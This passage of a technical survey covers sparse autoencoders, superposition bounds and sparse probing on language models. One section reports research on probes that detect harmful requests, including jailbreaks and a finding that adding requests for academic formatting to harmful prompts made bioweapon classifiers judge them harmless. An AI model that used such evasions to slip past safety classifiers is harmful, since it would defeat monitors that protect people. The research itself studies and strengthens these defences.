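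Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to features that are either present or absent, where the decoder only has to compare each reading with a threshold. If no threshold on the weighted sum separates present from absent features, adding a bias or applying an increasing function such as a ReLU won't separate them either, because a bias only moves the threshold and an increasing function never reverses the order of two readings.

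### A million features, a hundred of them active

For p = 1,000,000 and k = 100, k ln(p/k) is about 920 and (k²/ln k)·ln(p/k) is 20,000. Both figures set unknown constants to one, so they compare growth rates and do not predict how many neurons are needed. For basis pursuit, the approximation n = 2k ln(p/n) gives about 1,300 neurons. The exact threshold for Gaussian directions is about 1,310, or 1,200 if the decoder knows that activities are never negative. These thresholds apply to nearly every combination of active features, whereas Garg and colleagues require linear decoding to work for every combination.

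Their lower bound also does not cover this example, because it assumes t > √(5k³/p). Here the tolerance t would have to exceed 2.24, but a decoder that always answers zero already has an error of at most 1. At a tolerance of 0.5, the theorem applies to 100 active features only if there are more than 20 million features. Garg and colleagues call the restriction "not very consequential" because they have in mind k of order log p, which is about 14 for a million features. They state the version with thresholds for all k below √p, but the step that uses Alon's theorem needs p > k²(4k + 1), which is about four million in this case.

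The upper bound is no more informative. At a tolerance of 0.5 it asks for 2.2 million neurons, more than one for each feature.

### One layer with a ReLU

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives sharper answers for the decoder of the toy networks. Features are either present (1) or absent (0), and decoding succeeds if f̂ is positive exactly where f is. For given directions, some bias b achieves this for every combination of up to k features if and only if each feature j meets a condition on the inner products of dⱼ with the other directions. The sum of the k largest positive products, plus the sum of the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative products, must be less than ‖dⱼ‖².

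The first sum is the highest reading that feature j can have when it is absent. The second is the most that other features can lower its reading when it is present. A threshold can separate the two cases exactly when the inequality holds. Anyone who knows the directions can check the inequality in about p²n operations, which is not true of the null space property.

In the three-neuron example, the inner products of d₄ with the other directions are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The inequality holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2, so the limit is one active feature, the same as for basis pursuit. In the tetrahedron, all inner products are −1/3. The decoder recovers any combination of up to three of the four features, even with a bias of zero. Basis pursuit failed on the tetrahedron with two active features because it had to allow for negative activities.

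An equiangular tight frame is a set of directions that attains the Welch bound, with every pair having the same absolute cosine μ. When p is larger than n + 1, at least one feature in such a frame has enough positive and enough negative inner products to produce the worst case, and the inequality becomes (2k − 1)μ < 1. This is the coherence bound, which was only a guarantee for basis pursuit but is the exact limit for one ReLU layer. A layer of 4,096 neurons with 16,384 equiangular features can handle at most 37 active features at once. With a million features and 100 active, the layer would need about 38,100 neurons, if a frame of that size exists.

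Random directions do far worse when every combination of active features must work. The paper's guarantee for Gaussian directions would reach 100 active features only at about five million neurons, beyond the sizes it covers. A rough calculation suggests that the proof accounts for much of this number, but not all of it. Among a million random directions in a space of n neurons, take the 100 with the largest positive cosines to a given direction and the 99 with the most negative. The absolute values of these cosines add up to about 790/√n, so keeping the sum below 1 requires more than 600,000 neurons.

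The same inequality also gives a lower bound on n for the example, whatever the directions and even if the probe vectors differ from them. Scale each probe vector so that its inner product with its own feature's direction is 1. Its k largest positive responses to other features must then add up to less than 1, so all further positive responses are below 1/k. By the same reasoning, all but k − 1 of the negative responses are below 1/(k − 1) in absolute value. The squares of all p responses of a probe vector therefore add up to less than 2 + p/(k − 1)², or about 104. In a table with rank n and trace p, the squares of all entries add up to at least p²/n, by the same argument that led to the Welch bound, so n must be at least p/104, or about 9,600. A decoder that applies one weighted sum and one threshold per feature thus needs n to be at least seven times the basis pursuit threshold if it has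 to handle every combination.

The ReLU layer needs fewer neurons if it is allowed to fail on rare combinations of features. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability k/p, and the bias subtracts the average interference. If the rows of D are orthogonal and of equal length, the remaining interference in each reading has a variance of at most about k/n, so its typical size is at most about √(k/n), although it can reach kμ in the worst case. The paper proves that the layer identifies exactly which features are active with high probability for k up to order n/log p, provided the coherence is well below 1/log p. For a million equiangular features with 100 active on average, the formula gives about 19,000 neurons at a failure probability of 1%.

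### Every combination or almost every one

Vompa's guarantee reverses what is fixed and what is random. He fixes the set of active features and draws the directions uniformly from all possible ones. The strengths may follow any joint distribution on the interval from −1 to 1 that doesn't depend on the directions. Without noise, reading along the directions has an error below t for all p features, with a failure probability of at most P, if

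n ≥ (2k/t²)·ln(2p/P).

For t = 0.5 and P = 1%, this is about 15,300 neurons. Treating the interference as exactly normal lowers the figure to about 13,100. In Vompa's simulations, with up to 4,096 features and 512 neurons, the observed failure rate approached the rate predicted by the normal approximation as failures became rare.

The results allow different kinds of correlation:

| Result | Neurons in the example | Similar directions | Co-occurring features |
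|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit threshold, Gaussian directions | 1,310 | Only by chance | Allowed, if unrelated to the angles |
| Garg and colleagues, sufficient number | 2.2 million | Allowed, with suitable probe vectors | Allowed in every combination |
| Lower bound from the trace, any linear decoder | At least 9,600 | Allowed | Allowed in every combination |
| *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, equiangular, worst case | 38,100 | Excluded, although the general inequality covers any directions | Allowed in every combination |
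| *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, random supports | 19,000 | Excluded: all cosines below 0.04 | Excluded |
| Vompa | 15,300 | Only by chance | Allowed, if unrelated to the angles |

The linear growth in k that Vompa found is compatible with the quadratic growth that Garg and colleagues proved. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million. At n = 15,300, the 100 features with the largest positive cosines to an absent feature would together raise its reading by about 3.2. When the 100 features are chosen without regard to the angles, the cosines mostly cancel and the reading typically changes by 0.08. Random directions at this n therefore fail on some combinations, but those combinations make up at most about 1% of inputs on average.

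Which figure applies to a trained network depends on whether its inputs favor the bad combinations. Even a very slight tendency would be enough, since 100 active features with an average cosine of 0.005 with an absent one raise its reading by 0.5, which is the whole tolerance. Random cosines at this size are typically about 0.008, so nobody would notice the tendency by looking at individual pairs. A probe vector that differs from the feature's direction can sometimes cancel such a shift, as in the construction with two extra neurons. Training might also arrange the directions to reduce interference between features that occur together, as in the octahedron, where such features do not interfere at all.

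Linear decoding is also harder when active features have unequal strengths. To separate active from inactive features with one threshold, Vompa's guarantee requires a tolerance below half the strength of the weakest active feature. If that feature has a tenth of the maximum strength, the tolerance t falls to 0.05 and the number of neurons that suffices rises a hundredfold, to 1.5 million. The noiseless threshold for basis pursuit doesn't depend on the strengths.

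### Sparsity and angles in real networks

Applying any of these formulas to a language model requires k, p and the angles, but researchers have no firm values for them. The number of active features in an SAE usually results from how it was trained. Vompa trained SAEs on one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B and one layer of the image model CLIP, and fixed k at 32 in both, so 32 is not a measurement of either network.

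Evidence about the angles between feature directions is mostly indirect. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites a report that weight matrices in GPT-2 have some properties of equiangular tight frames, but the columns of a weight matrix are not necessarily feature directions. Vompa cites work from 2019 that found language model representations are not spread evenly over all directions. This could be because many feature directions share a component, as in the construction of Garg and colleagues, or because a few features are active most of the time.

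Comparing decoders gives another hint about whether interference limits a single-pass encoder. If it does, an encoder that repeatedly subtracts what it has explained and encodes the remainder should do better. On CLIP, the share of variance that the SAE explained rose from 70% with one pass to 76% with 16 refinements, and matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time, achieved about the same. On Qwen3-4B, every version explained about 99.9%, so Vompa also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's output replaced the original activations. The increase was 0.10 with one pass, 0.13 with 16 refinements and 0.04 with matching pursuit.

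Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage to a few extremely large activations in the language model, which the method can subtract before looking for weaker features. The gain may therefore come more from differences in feature strength than from the number of active features. Better reconstruction also doesn't show that an SAE found the right features. Researchers can check that directly only when they have planted the features themselves. Vompa says the connection between linear accessibility and how language models work is speculative.

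## Sparse probes on autoencoder features, from 2023

In a layer with superposition, a probe has to combine several neurons to pick out a phrase such as "social security". If every feature had its own coordinate, a probe with k = 1 could detect any concept that the network represents as a single feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for such coordinates by training an SAE on a one-layer language model, and found many interpretable features. Other researchers then began to fit sparse probes to SAE features, partly to test the SAEs and partly in the hope of building better probes.

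### Probing as a test of the autoencoder

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, credit Gao and colleagues (2024) with turning the k-sparse probe of Gurnee and colleagues into a test of SAE quality. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the test in *SAEBench*, now the standard set of SAE evaluations. For each concept, it works as follows:

1. Run the language model and the SAE on texts labeled for the concept, and record the value of every SAE feature.
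2. For each SAE feature, compare its mean on texts with the concept and on texts without it. Keep the k features with the largest absolute differences.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those k features.
4. Measure its accuracy on new texts, and repeat for other values of k.

High accuracy at small k suggests that the concept corresponds to a few SAE features. The original version of the test uses five collections of text, including biographies labeled by profession, product reviews and computer code. A newer version uses 113 datasets.

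Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran both versions on one SAE with different random seeds. At k = 1 in the original version, two SAEs must differ by about 3.5 percentage points to be reliably distinguished by a single run of each. In the newer version, 0.4 points is enough. He also trained four SAEs that differed in one setting, with three training seeds each. At k = 1 in the original version, a different SAE scored best for each seed. The rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 were negatively correlated (−0.4).

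An SAE can score well on sparse probing even without learned directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests, including sparse probing. Gurnee and colleagues had similarly found that a probe on eight random neurons did fairly well.

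### Words that begin with L

Even with unlimited data, accuracy at k = 1 can be low because of how an SAE divides up a concept, such as words that begin with the letter L. In feature splitting, several features each cover part of the concept. In feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024), a feature appears to track a general concept but fails to fire on some examples of it because more specific features fire instead.

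Suppose an SAE has one feature for words with a lowercase l and another for words with a capital L. Half of all the words in the data are L-words, and 70% of those are lowercase. A probe with k = 1 that uses the lowercase feature misses the capitals and has an accuracy of 85%. With k = 2, the probe can use both features, which are easy to understand, and reach 100%. The two features never fire on the same word, and their correlation is about −0.31. The network itself may have two features here, in which case the SAE has made no mistake. Chanin uses the same example to point out that a human concept need not be a single feature of the network.

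Absorption is harder to notice. Let every L-word have the activation d_L, and let the word "lion" add a perpendicular direction d_lion, both of length one. An SAE with one feature for each direction activates both on "lion" with strength 1, for an l1 norm of 2. Another SAE could give its lion feature the direction (d_L + d_lion)/√2. This feature rebuilds the activation for "lion" alone, with strength √2, so the l1 norm falls to 1.41 and the reconstruction is still perfect. The L feature then has to stay silent on "lion", which a single-pass encoder can achieve by computing

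ReLU(⟨d_L − d_lion, h⟩).

This is 1 on other L-words and 0 on "lion". Training for sparsity therefore favors an L feature with a gap in it.

Suppose that 20 common words each have a feature of this kind, and that each word makes up 2% of the L-words in the data. The L feature fires on the remaining 60% of L-words, so a probe with k = 1 has an accuracy of 80%. Each of the 20 word features can add one percentage point, so a perfect probe needs all 21 SAE features.

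Selection by mean difference is unlikely to find the word features. The mean of the L feature differs by 0.6 between L-words and other words, while the mean of a word feature differs by only 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. With 500 labeled words in each class, an irrelevant SAE feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically shows a difference of about 0.03 by chance. The Lasso also has difficulty with so many relevant inputs, because an irrelevant SAE feature can violate the irrepresentable condition even if its correlation with each relevant input is only about 0.05.

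Absorption also reverses the sign of a correlation. Every "lion" is an L-word, so the network's features for L and "lion" are positively correlated in this data, at about 0.10. The corresponding SAE features never fire together, and their correlation is about −0.07. Someone who studied only the SAE features would conclude that the two concepts exclude each other.

A linear probe on the activation itself can use the direction d_L to classify every word correctly, although no single SAE feature carries all the information needed to do so.

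*SAEBench* has a separate test for absorption, also based on the first letters of words. According to Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, that test first uses k-sparse probing to find the main SAE features for each letter.

### Sixteen SAE features for every label

A typical probing dataset has about a thousand labels, while the smallest SAEs in common use have 16,384 features. With 1,024 labels, the ratio of labels to features, n/p, is 1/16. Selecting features at this ratio is possible only if the weights are sparse. If the SAE features were independent and a weighted sum of them gave the labels exactly, basis pursuit could recover up to about 168 nonzero weights. With noisy labels, Wainwright's formula limits the Lasso to about 50.

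The same formula gives the number of labels that the Lasso needs to find k relevant features among independent ones:

| SAE features (p) | n/p with 1,024 labels | Labels for k = 16 | Labels for k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1/16 | 330 | 2,600 |
| 131,072 | 1/128 | 390 | 3,150 |
| 1,048,576 | 1/1,024 | 460 | 3,700 |

Widening the SAE 64-fold raises the number of labels needed by only about 40%, because that number grows with the logarithm of p. Correlated features can raise it much more. A thousand labels may therefore be enough to select 16 features, but not 128. These figures are only a guide, since SAE features aren't Gaussian and most probes use logistic regression.

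Selecting by mean difference avoids running the Lasso on all the features, but it scores each feature separately. If the values of 16,384 irrelevant features were roughly Gaussian, the largest chance difference among them would be about 0.25 standard deviations with 512 texts in each class, and about 0.8 with 50. So with a thousand labels, a feature that differs greatly between the classes is almost certainly associated with the label, though it may still be the wrong feature, like the general French neuron.

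The problem is milder for a probe on raw activations. Activation vectors in the language model Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 entries, so 1,024 labels give n/p = 2/7. With 36,000 labels, there would be about ten per weight, and the probe would no longer be undersampled. Even with fewer labels, a dense probe with a squared penalty does not have to select features. It can spread its weights over correlated entries and still predict well.

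### One hundred and thirteen datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features make better probes in practice. They reasoned that if SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less prone to error when labels are scarce or unreliable. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, including the compound-word and biographical-fact tasks from Gurnee and colleagues. Other tasks were to determine whether a headline had appeared on the front page, a sentence was grammatical, or a text was spam.

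For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues recorded the activation of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, in layer 20, where probes on raw activations worked best. The SAE probes were l1-penalized logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 SAE features with the largest mean differences. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features. For each size, they used the least sparse SAE available, because these gave the best probes in preliminary tests. The number of SAE features mattered little.

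They compared the SAE probes with five methods that work on raw activations:

- logistic regression with a squared penalty
- logistic regression on the principal components
- nearest neighbors, which copies the labels of similar examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- small neural networks

Kantamneni and colleagues measured each probe's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Picking the best of many SAE probes by their test results would have overstated how well they perform, so the study simulated a researcher who chooses a method on validation data. It compared the test AUC of the method chosen from five baselines with that of the method chosen from the baselines and the SAE probes together. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered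 the average test AUC.

They then made the tasks harder in several ways:

| Difficulty | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain at any ratio |
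| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse on average |
| Distribution shift | Translated or altered texts, on eight tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The comparison changed for label noise and distribution shift because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. With very little data, the researcher often chose an SAE probe, but mainly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the rules broke ties in favor of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that offering more SAE probes also gives more opportunities to overfit the validation data. But the best SAE probe also did worse than the baseline in a direct comparison.

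On one task, distribution shift hurt performance because a single SAE feature did not carry over from English to French. The feature, which responded to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones, where it did not fire on the phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank eight SAE features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another, but did not help identify politicians. These gains were small compared with the losses from the shift, so irrelevant features in the probes were not the main problem.

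The results for scarce data, imbalance and label noise also held for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Probe performance trended slightly upward across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### A stronger baseline

These results seemed to contradict earlier work at Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues fitted probes to detect dangerous questions about biological weapons. They used max-pooling, which records the highest value each SAE feature reaches anywhere in a prompt. With this method, SAE probes did better than raw-activation probes on every synthetic test set, though not on questions written by people. On questions in other languages and encodings, the AUC was 0.96 for SAE features and 0.90 for raw activations.

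Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling on 60 of their datasets. Using only the last token, SAE probes had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the SAE features raised this to 19.6%. Max-pooling works poorly on raw activations because their individual entries have no special meaning, so they built a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to and averages its readings over them. When both the SAE probes and the baselines could be either last-token or pooled, the SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

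The two lead researchers wrote in a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that their results were "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. Promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported better results for SAE probes. They pooled over tokens, used all the SAE features, and set each value to 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues note that the competing probes in that work used only a single token. Thresholding worsened performance in their own pooled experiment.

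### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported tests of SAE probes on a more practically important task, recognizing when a user asks for something harmful. They fitted probes to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B with 4,046 training examples, slightly more than the number of entries in an activation vector. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and some harmless prompts contained text that looked harmful. The team used another 3,850 examples, from other datasets and with different jailbreaks, to test whether the probes also worked in new conditions.

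Dense linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new data. A probe on one SAE feature could not fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 SAE features fitted the training data and worked on similar examples, but did distinctly worse than dense probes on the new data. The team had expected the opposite, because a sparse probe is less able to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

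Smith and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which requires no feature selection. On the new data, these probes too did significantly worse than probes on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, which no choice of k could recover, and that selecting the wrong features was not the whole explanation.

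The team gives two possible reasons for the failure. The SAE may have missed a feature for harmful intent, or the model may have no such feature, in which case the dense probe combines many other concepts. The experiment does not distinguish between them. Partly because of these results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority, but still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behavior.

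In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight *SAEBench* tasks. On the small model Pythia-70M, SAE features and raw activations both gave an average accuracy of 92.21%. On Gemma-2-2B, raw activations gave 95.62% and SAE features 94.63%, with raw activations ahead on seven of the eight tasks. This small deficit is consistent with the earlier results. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that SAEs do worst on new combinations of concepts, which these tasks don't test.

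### Accurate probes on the wrong features

It is now fairly well established that SAE probes predict less well than dense probes for concepts that researchers can label. Whether they misidentify features is a separate question. In the L-word example with absorption, the best SAE feature reaches only 80%, although it responds to words that begin with L. A dense probe can reach 100% without identifying any feature, so its success is not evidence that the SAE features are wrong.

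An SAE feature can also classify well without representing the concept being probed. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single feature on each task. The same feature was best for three different topics in a collection of news articles, with an AUC of about 0.99 each time. One feature can't represent three different topics, and they attribute its success to differences in text length. For identifying headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, the best feature responded to strings of numbers and had an AUC of 0.78. For telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, a feature that fired mainly on punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts in that dataset tended to end with a period, and the human ones with a space.

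Dense probes can have the same problem. A logistic regression on the raw activations for the ChatGPT task also responded most strongly to punctuation. A researcher can look up what an SAE feature responds to, but has to run a dense probe on a large body of text to find out the same thing. However, the descriptions of SAE features, which language models usually write, can be wrong. One SAE feature detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, but was described as responding to the names of researchers.

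Probes can be highly accurate even when an SAE's feature directions are poor. On artificial data with known features, Chanin found that probes with k = 16 detected single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, but the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept that SAEs may be less effective when a researcher already knows which concept to look for, as in all the comparisons above. But they argue that SAEs are especially useful for finding concepts nobody thought to label. Finding such concepts depends more on identification than on prediction.

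The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through one SAE feature that a widely used dataset of grammatical sentences contained many wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. But the researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression revealed the same errors. They still see a theoretical advantage for SAEs, because an SAE probe can separate several reasons for the same prediction that a dense probe combines into one direction.

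The biological weapons classifiers are a more favorable example for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE feature for the formatting of academic papers counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. They wrote three requests for such formatting and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe classified almost all of the resulting prompts as harmless. For comparison, they also looked for weaknesses by examining the raw-activation probe's largest weights. This led them to polite phrases of thanks, which fooled both classifiers far less often. The SAE helped them find a flaw in a classifier that did not use SAE features, although on only one task and with largely synthetic training data.

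## Tests in which the true features are known

On artificial data, probes on SAE features can be over 99% accurate even though the SAE's directions match the true ones poorly. Nobody can measure that match on a language model, because its true features are unknown. To test directly whether a method identifies the true features, researchers have to create the features themselves. They choose the directions in D, draw a sparse activity vector f, compute the activation h = Df, and give the method only h.

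### Scoring a recovered feature

SAE features come in no particular order, so scoring starts by pairing them with the planted features, usually one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Three kinds of score are in use:

- The cosine to the true direction compares an SAE feature's decoder column with the planted direction. It judges the dictionary (the set of learned directions) and ignores the encoder.
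- Support recovery compares the features that the encoder marks as active with those that really are. Its scores are precision and recall, as for probes.
- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation, across activations, between an SAE feature's value and the true activity, averaged over all pairs. It depends on both the dictionary and the encoder.

The term "MCC" is ambiguous. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses it for the average cosine, so its values are not comparable with correlations of activities.

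The L-word example shows why one score is not enough. The SAE feature for L had exactly the right direction (cosine 1) but did not activate on 20 common words, which made up 40% of L-words. Its precision was 1, but its recall was 0.6 and its correlation with the true activity was only 0.65.

### Withheld combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues planted between 50 and 10,000 features with random Gaussian directions. In the main experiments, ten features were active on each input, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1. The label was whether the strength of feature 1 exceeded 0.5. In the training data, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list. In the test data, feature 1 was always active and the other active features came from the second half. A classifier that detected feature 1 partly through the features that accompanied it in training would therefore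 do worse on the test data.

Linear probes have this weakness even when they make no errors on the training data. The paper analyzes a small case with three features, two neurons and at most two features active. Let the three directions lie 120 degrees apart, with d₁ twice as long as the others, so that d₃ = −½d₁ − d₂. Every activation then has the form c₁d₁ + c₂d₂, and a linear probe for feature 1 can give a positive result when c₁ > 0.5. This probe makes no errors if the training data contain only the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3). But when features 1 and 3 are active together, c₁ equals f₁ − f₃/2, so the probe misses feature 1 whenever f₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.5 + f₃/2. This happens on a quarter of these inputs.

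Basis pursuit restricted to nonnegative activities recovers all three pairs. Every solution has the form f + t(½, 1, 1), and the nonnegative solution with the smallest sum has at least one activity equal to zero.

In the larger experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared four kinds of method:

- a linear probe, which they fitted to the true activities of all the features
- SAEs of several designs, with one SAE feature available for each planted feature
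- learned sparse coding, which alternates between solving the Lasso for each activation and updating the directions
- sparse coding with the true directions

They then fitted the same kind of logistic classifier to each method's output. When sparse coding used the true directions, the classifier was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations at every size. The results section gives sparse coding's MCC with these directions as at least 0.95, while the conclusion gives it as at least 0.83. The first figure appears to be for familiar combinations and the second for withheld ones.

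When learned sparse coding could learn the directions, it reached an accuracy of 0.92 on the withheld combinations, against 0.83 for the linear probe. The limit for learning them was 500 features according to the results section, but 1,000 according to the conclusion. In larger problems it did worse than the probe, and at 10,000 features its MCC was only about 0.3. The SAEs did not consistently outperform the linear probe at any problem size.

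At 10,000 features, the linear probe still separated the two labels with an AUC of about 0.93, but its MCC fell to 0.07. The AUC is for feature 1 alone, while the MCC is an average over all 10,000 features.

Learned sparse coding may have collapsed partly because it had too little data. The number of training activations stayed at 5,000 while the number of features grew. With ten features active at a time, a typical feature is active in about 100 of these activations if there are 500 features, but in only five if there are 10,000. In a separate experiment with 100 features, the method's MCC was about 0.5 with 100 activations, when each feature is active about ten times, and 0.98 with 1,000, when each is active about 100 times. So the method failed at roughly the same number of examples per feature in both experiments. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not test whether size itself is the obstacle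 by increasing the data at the larger sizes.

The SAEs in the 100-feature experiment still performed poorly with more data. As the number of activations increased from 100 to 100,000, two designs leveled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45, and a third fell from 0.45 to below 0.1. The decoding problem was solvable, since the layer had 47 neurons, more than the basis pursuit threshold of about 33 for ten active features out of 100.

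### Swapping the encoder

An SAE can fail because its directions are wrong or because its encoder marks the wrong features as active. To tell these apart, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions of each trained SAE and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. If the encoder were the main problem, the MCC should have risen to the level of learned sparse coding, which was 0.75 to 0.95 where that method worked. In most cases it barely changed, and it was about 0.15 to 0.4 with either encoder. Varying λ over three orders of magnitude raised the MCC a little, for example from 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 features.

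With 5,000 features, both SAEs and learned sparse coding found poor directions, with an average cosine to the true ones of about 0.2 to 0.35. The paper does not give the number of neurons, but there were about 124 if it followed the rule n = 2k ln(p/k), which fits the 47 neurons above. In that many dimensions, the closest of 5,000 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.3 to it, so the methods may have learned almost nothing.

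The encoders did no better. An SAE with a ReLU marked about 120 of the 5,000 features as active, but only about one of them was. A Top-K SAE, which keeps only the k largest values, marked ten features, the correct number, but on average only 0.3 of them were active.

The Top-K SAE behaved differently in the problem with 100 features. Its learned directions had an average cosine of 0.93 to the true ones, and sparse coding with them reached an MCC of 0.87 on withheld combinations. With its own encoder, the SAE's MCC in the data experiment was no higher than 0.45, so the encoder was the larger fault. The paper is inconsistent about this, since the bottleneck is the dictionary in the main text but the encoder in an appendix on the number of neurons. On these figures, the dictionary limits most designs and all the large problems, and the encoder limits at least one design once the dictionary is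 good.

### The same methods on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran learned sparse coding on the eight *SAEBench* tasks for which SAEs had matched or trailed raw activations. The average test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Input to the probe | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sparse coding | 95.79 ± 0.06 | 92.38 ± 0.07 |
| Raw activations | 95.62 ± 0.04 | 92.21 ± 0.16 |
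| SAE features | 94.63 ± 0.05 | 92.21 ± 0.02 |

All figures come from three random seeds. In the corrected version of the paper, the errors reported for Gemma are standard errors, while those for Pythia are still standard deviations. The Pythia table also has a caption that describes Gemma.

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and beat raw activations on six. SAE features beat raw activations on one task, sorting news articles by topic, despite the text's claim that they never did. The difference, 94.62% to 94.55%, is well within the error.

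The advantage of sparse coding over raw activations is 0.17 points on both models. In the Pythia experiment, that is fewer than two of the 1,000 test texts per task, and the quoted errors include variation between seeds but not variation from the choice of texts. The Pythia experiment also used only 50,000 tokens to train a dictionary of 2,048 directions, far fewer than SAEs are usually trained on.

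Even a large advantage would be weak evidence of identification, because the probes were not k-sparse (they could use every entry of the sparse code) and nobody knows which entries they should have used. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text, and they present the result as evidence that sparse coding is feasible at this scale.

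### Errors that reconstruction does not penalize

An SAE may learn the wrong features because it is trained to minimize the error in the rebuilt activation, and different activities can rebuild the same activation, as in the three-neuron example.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified SAE whose encoder uses the same directions as its decoder, with no constant terms and no l1 penalty. The planted features are independent. If their directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons and the SAE has enough features, the true directions minimize the training loss, but the activities the SAE computes for those features can still be wrong.

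Suppose three features have directions of length one, 120 degrees apart, and activities (0.4, 0.2, 0). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), which shows what Cui and colleagues call feature shrinking in the first feature and feature vanishing in the second. Basis pursuit with nonnegative activities would recover the true activities. The paper's own example uses the activities (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), which produce the same activation as (0.4, 0.2, 0), so no decoder could determine from that activation which activities were the true ones.

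Cui and colleagues also prove that, as features become extremely rare, an SAE with the true directions minimizes the loss and recovers all activities. This solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many features as were planted. The result holds because almost every nonzero activation then comes from a single feature. The theorem requires that no two directions have a positive cosine, so inactive features give readings of zero or less, which the ReLU sets to zero.

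That requirement limits the theorem to at most two features per neuron, because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can have pairwise cosines of zero or below. The theorem also assumes that features occur independently.

### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* drops the assumption that features are independent and shows how co-occurrence can distort the learned directions. Its simplest experiment plants two features with perpendicular directions of length one and trains an SAE that has room for only one. The SAE often mixed the two, though ideally it would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2.

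A short calculation predicts when this happens. Suppose the SAE feature fires exactly when feature 1 is active. Let q₁ be the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is, and q₀ the probability when feature 1 is not. The squared error is then smallest if the SAE's constant contains q₀d₂ and its feature has the direction

d₁ + (q₁ − q₀)d₂.

| Relation between the features | q₁ | q₀ | Predicted share of d₂ | Result in the experiment |
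|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter of the share of d₁ |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive with a weak l1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative, even with a stronger penalty |

In the second case, letting the encoder adjust as well raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.24, close to the quarter found in the experiment. The resulting direction is the principal direction of the two features, as in the crowded toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Its cosine with d₁ is 0.97, so the mixing would barely lower a cosine score.

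A strong l1 penalty helps only with positive correlation, because the mixed feature then also fires when feature 2 is active alone, and those extra activations increase the penalty. In the second and fourth cases, mixing adds no activations.

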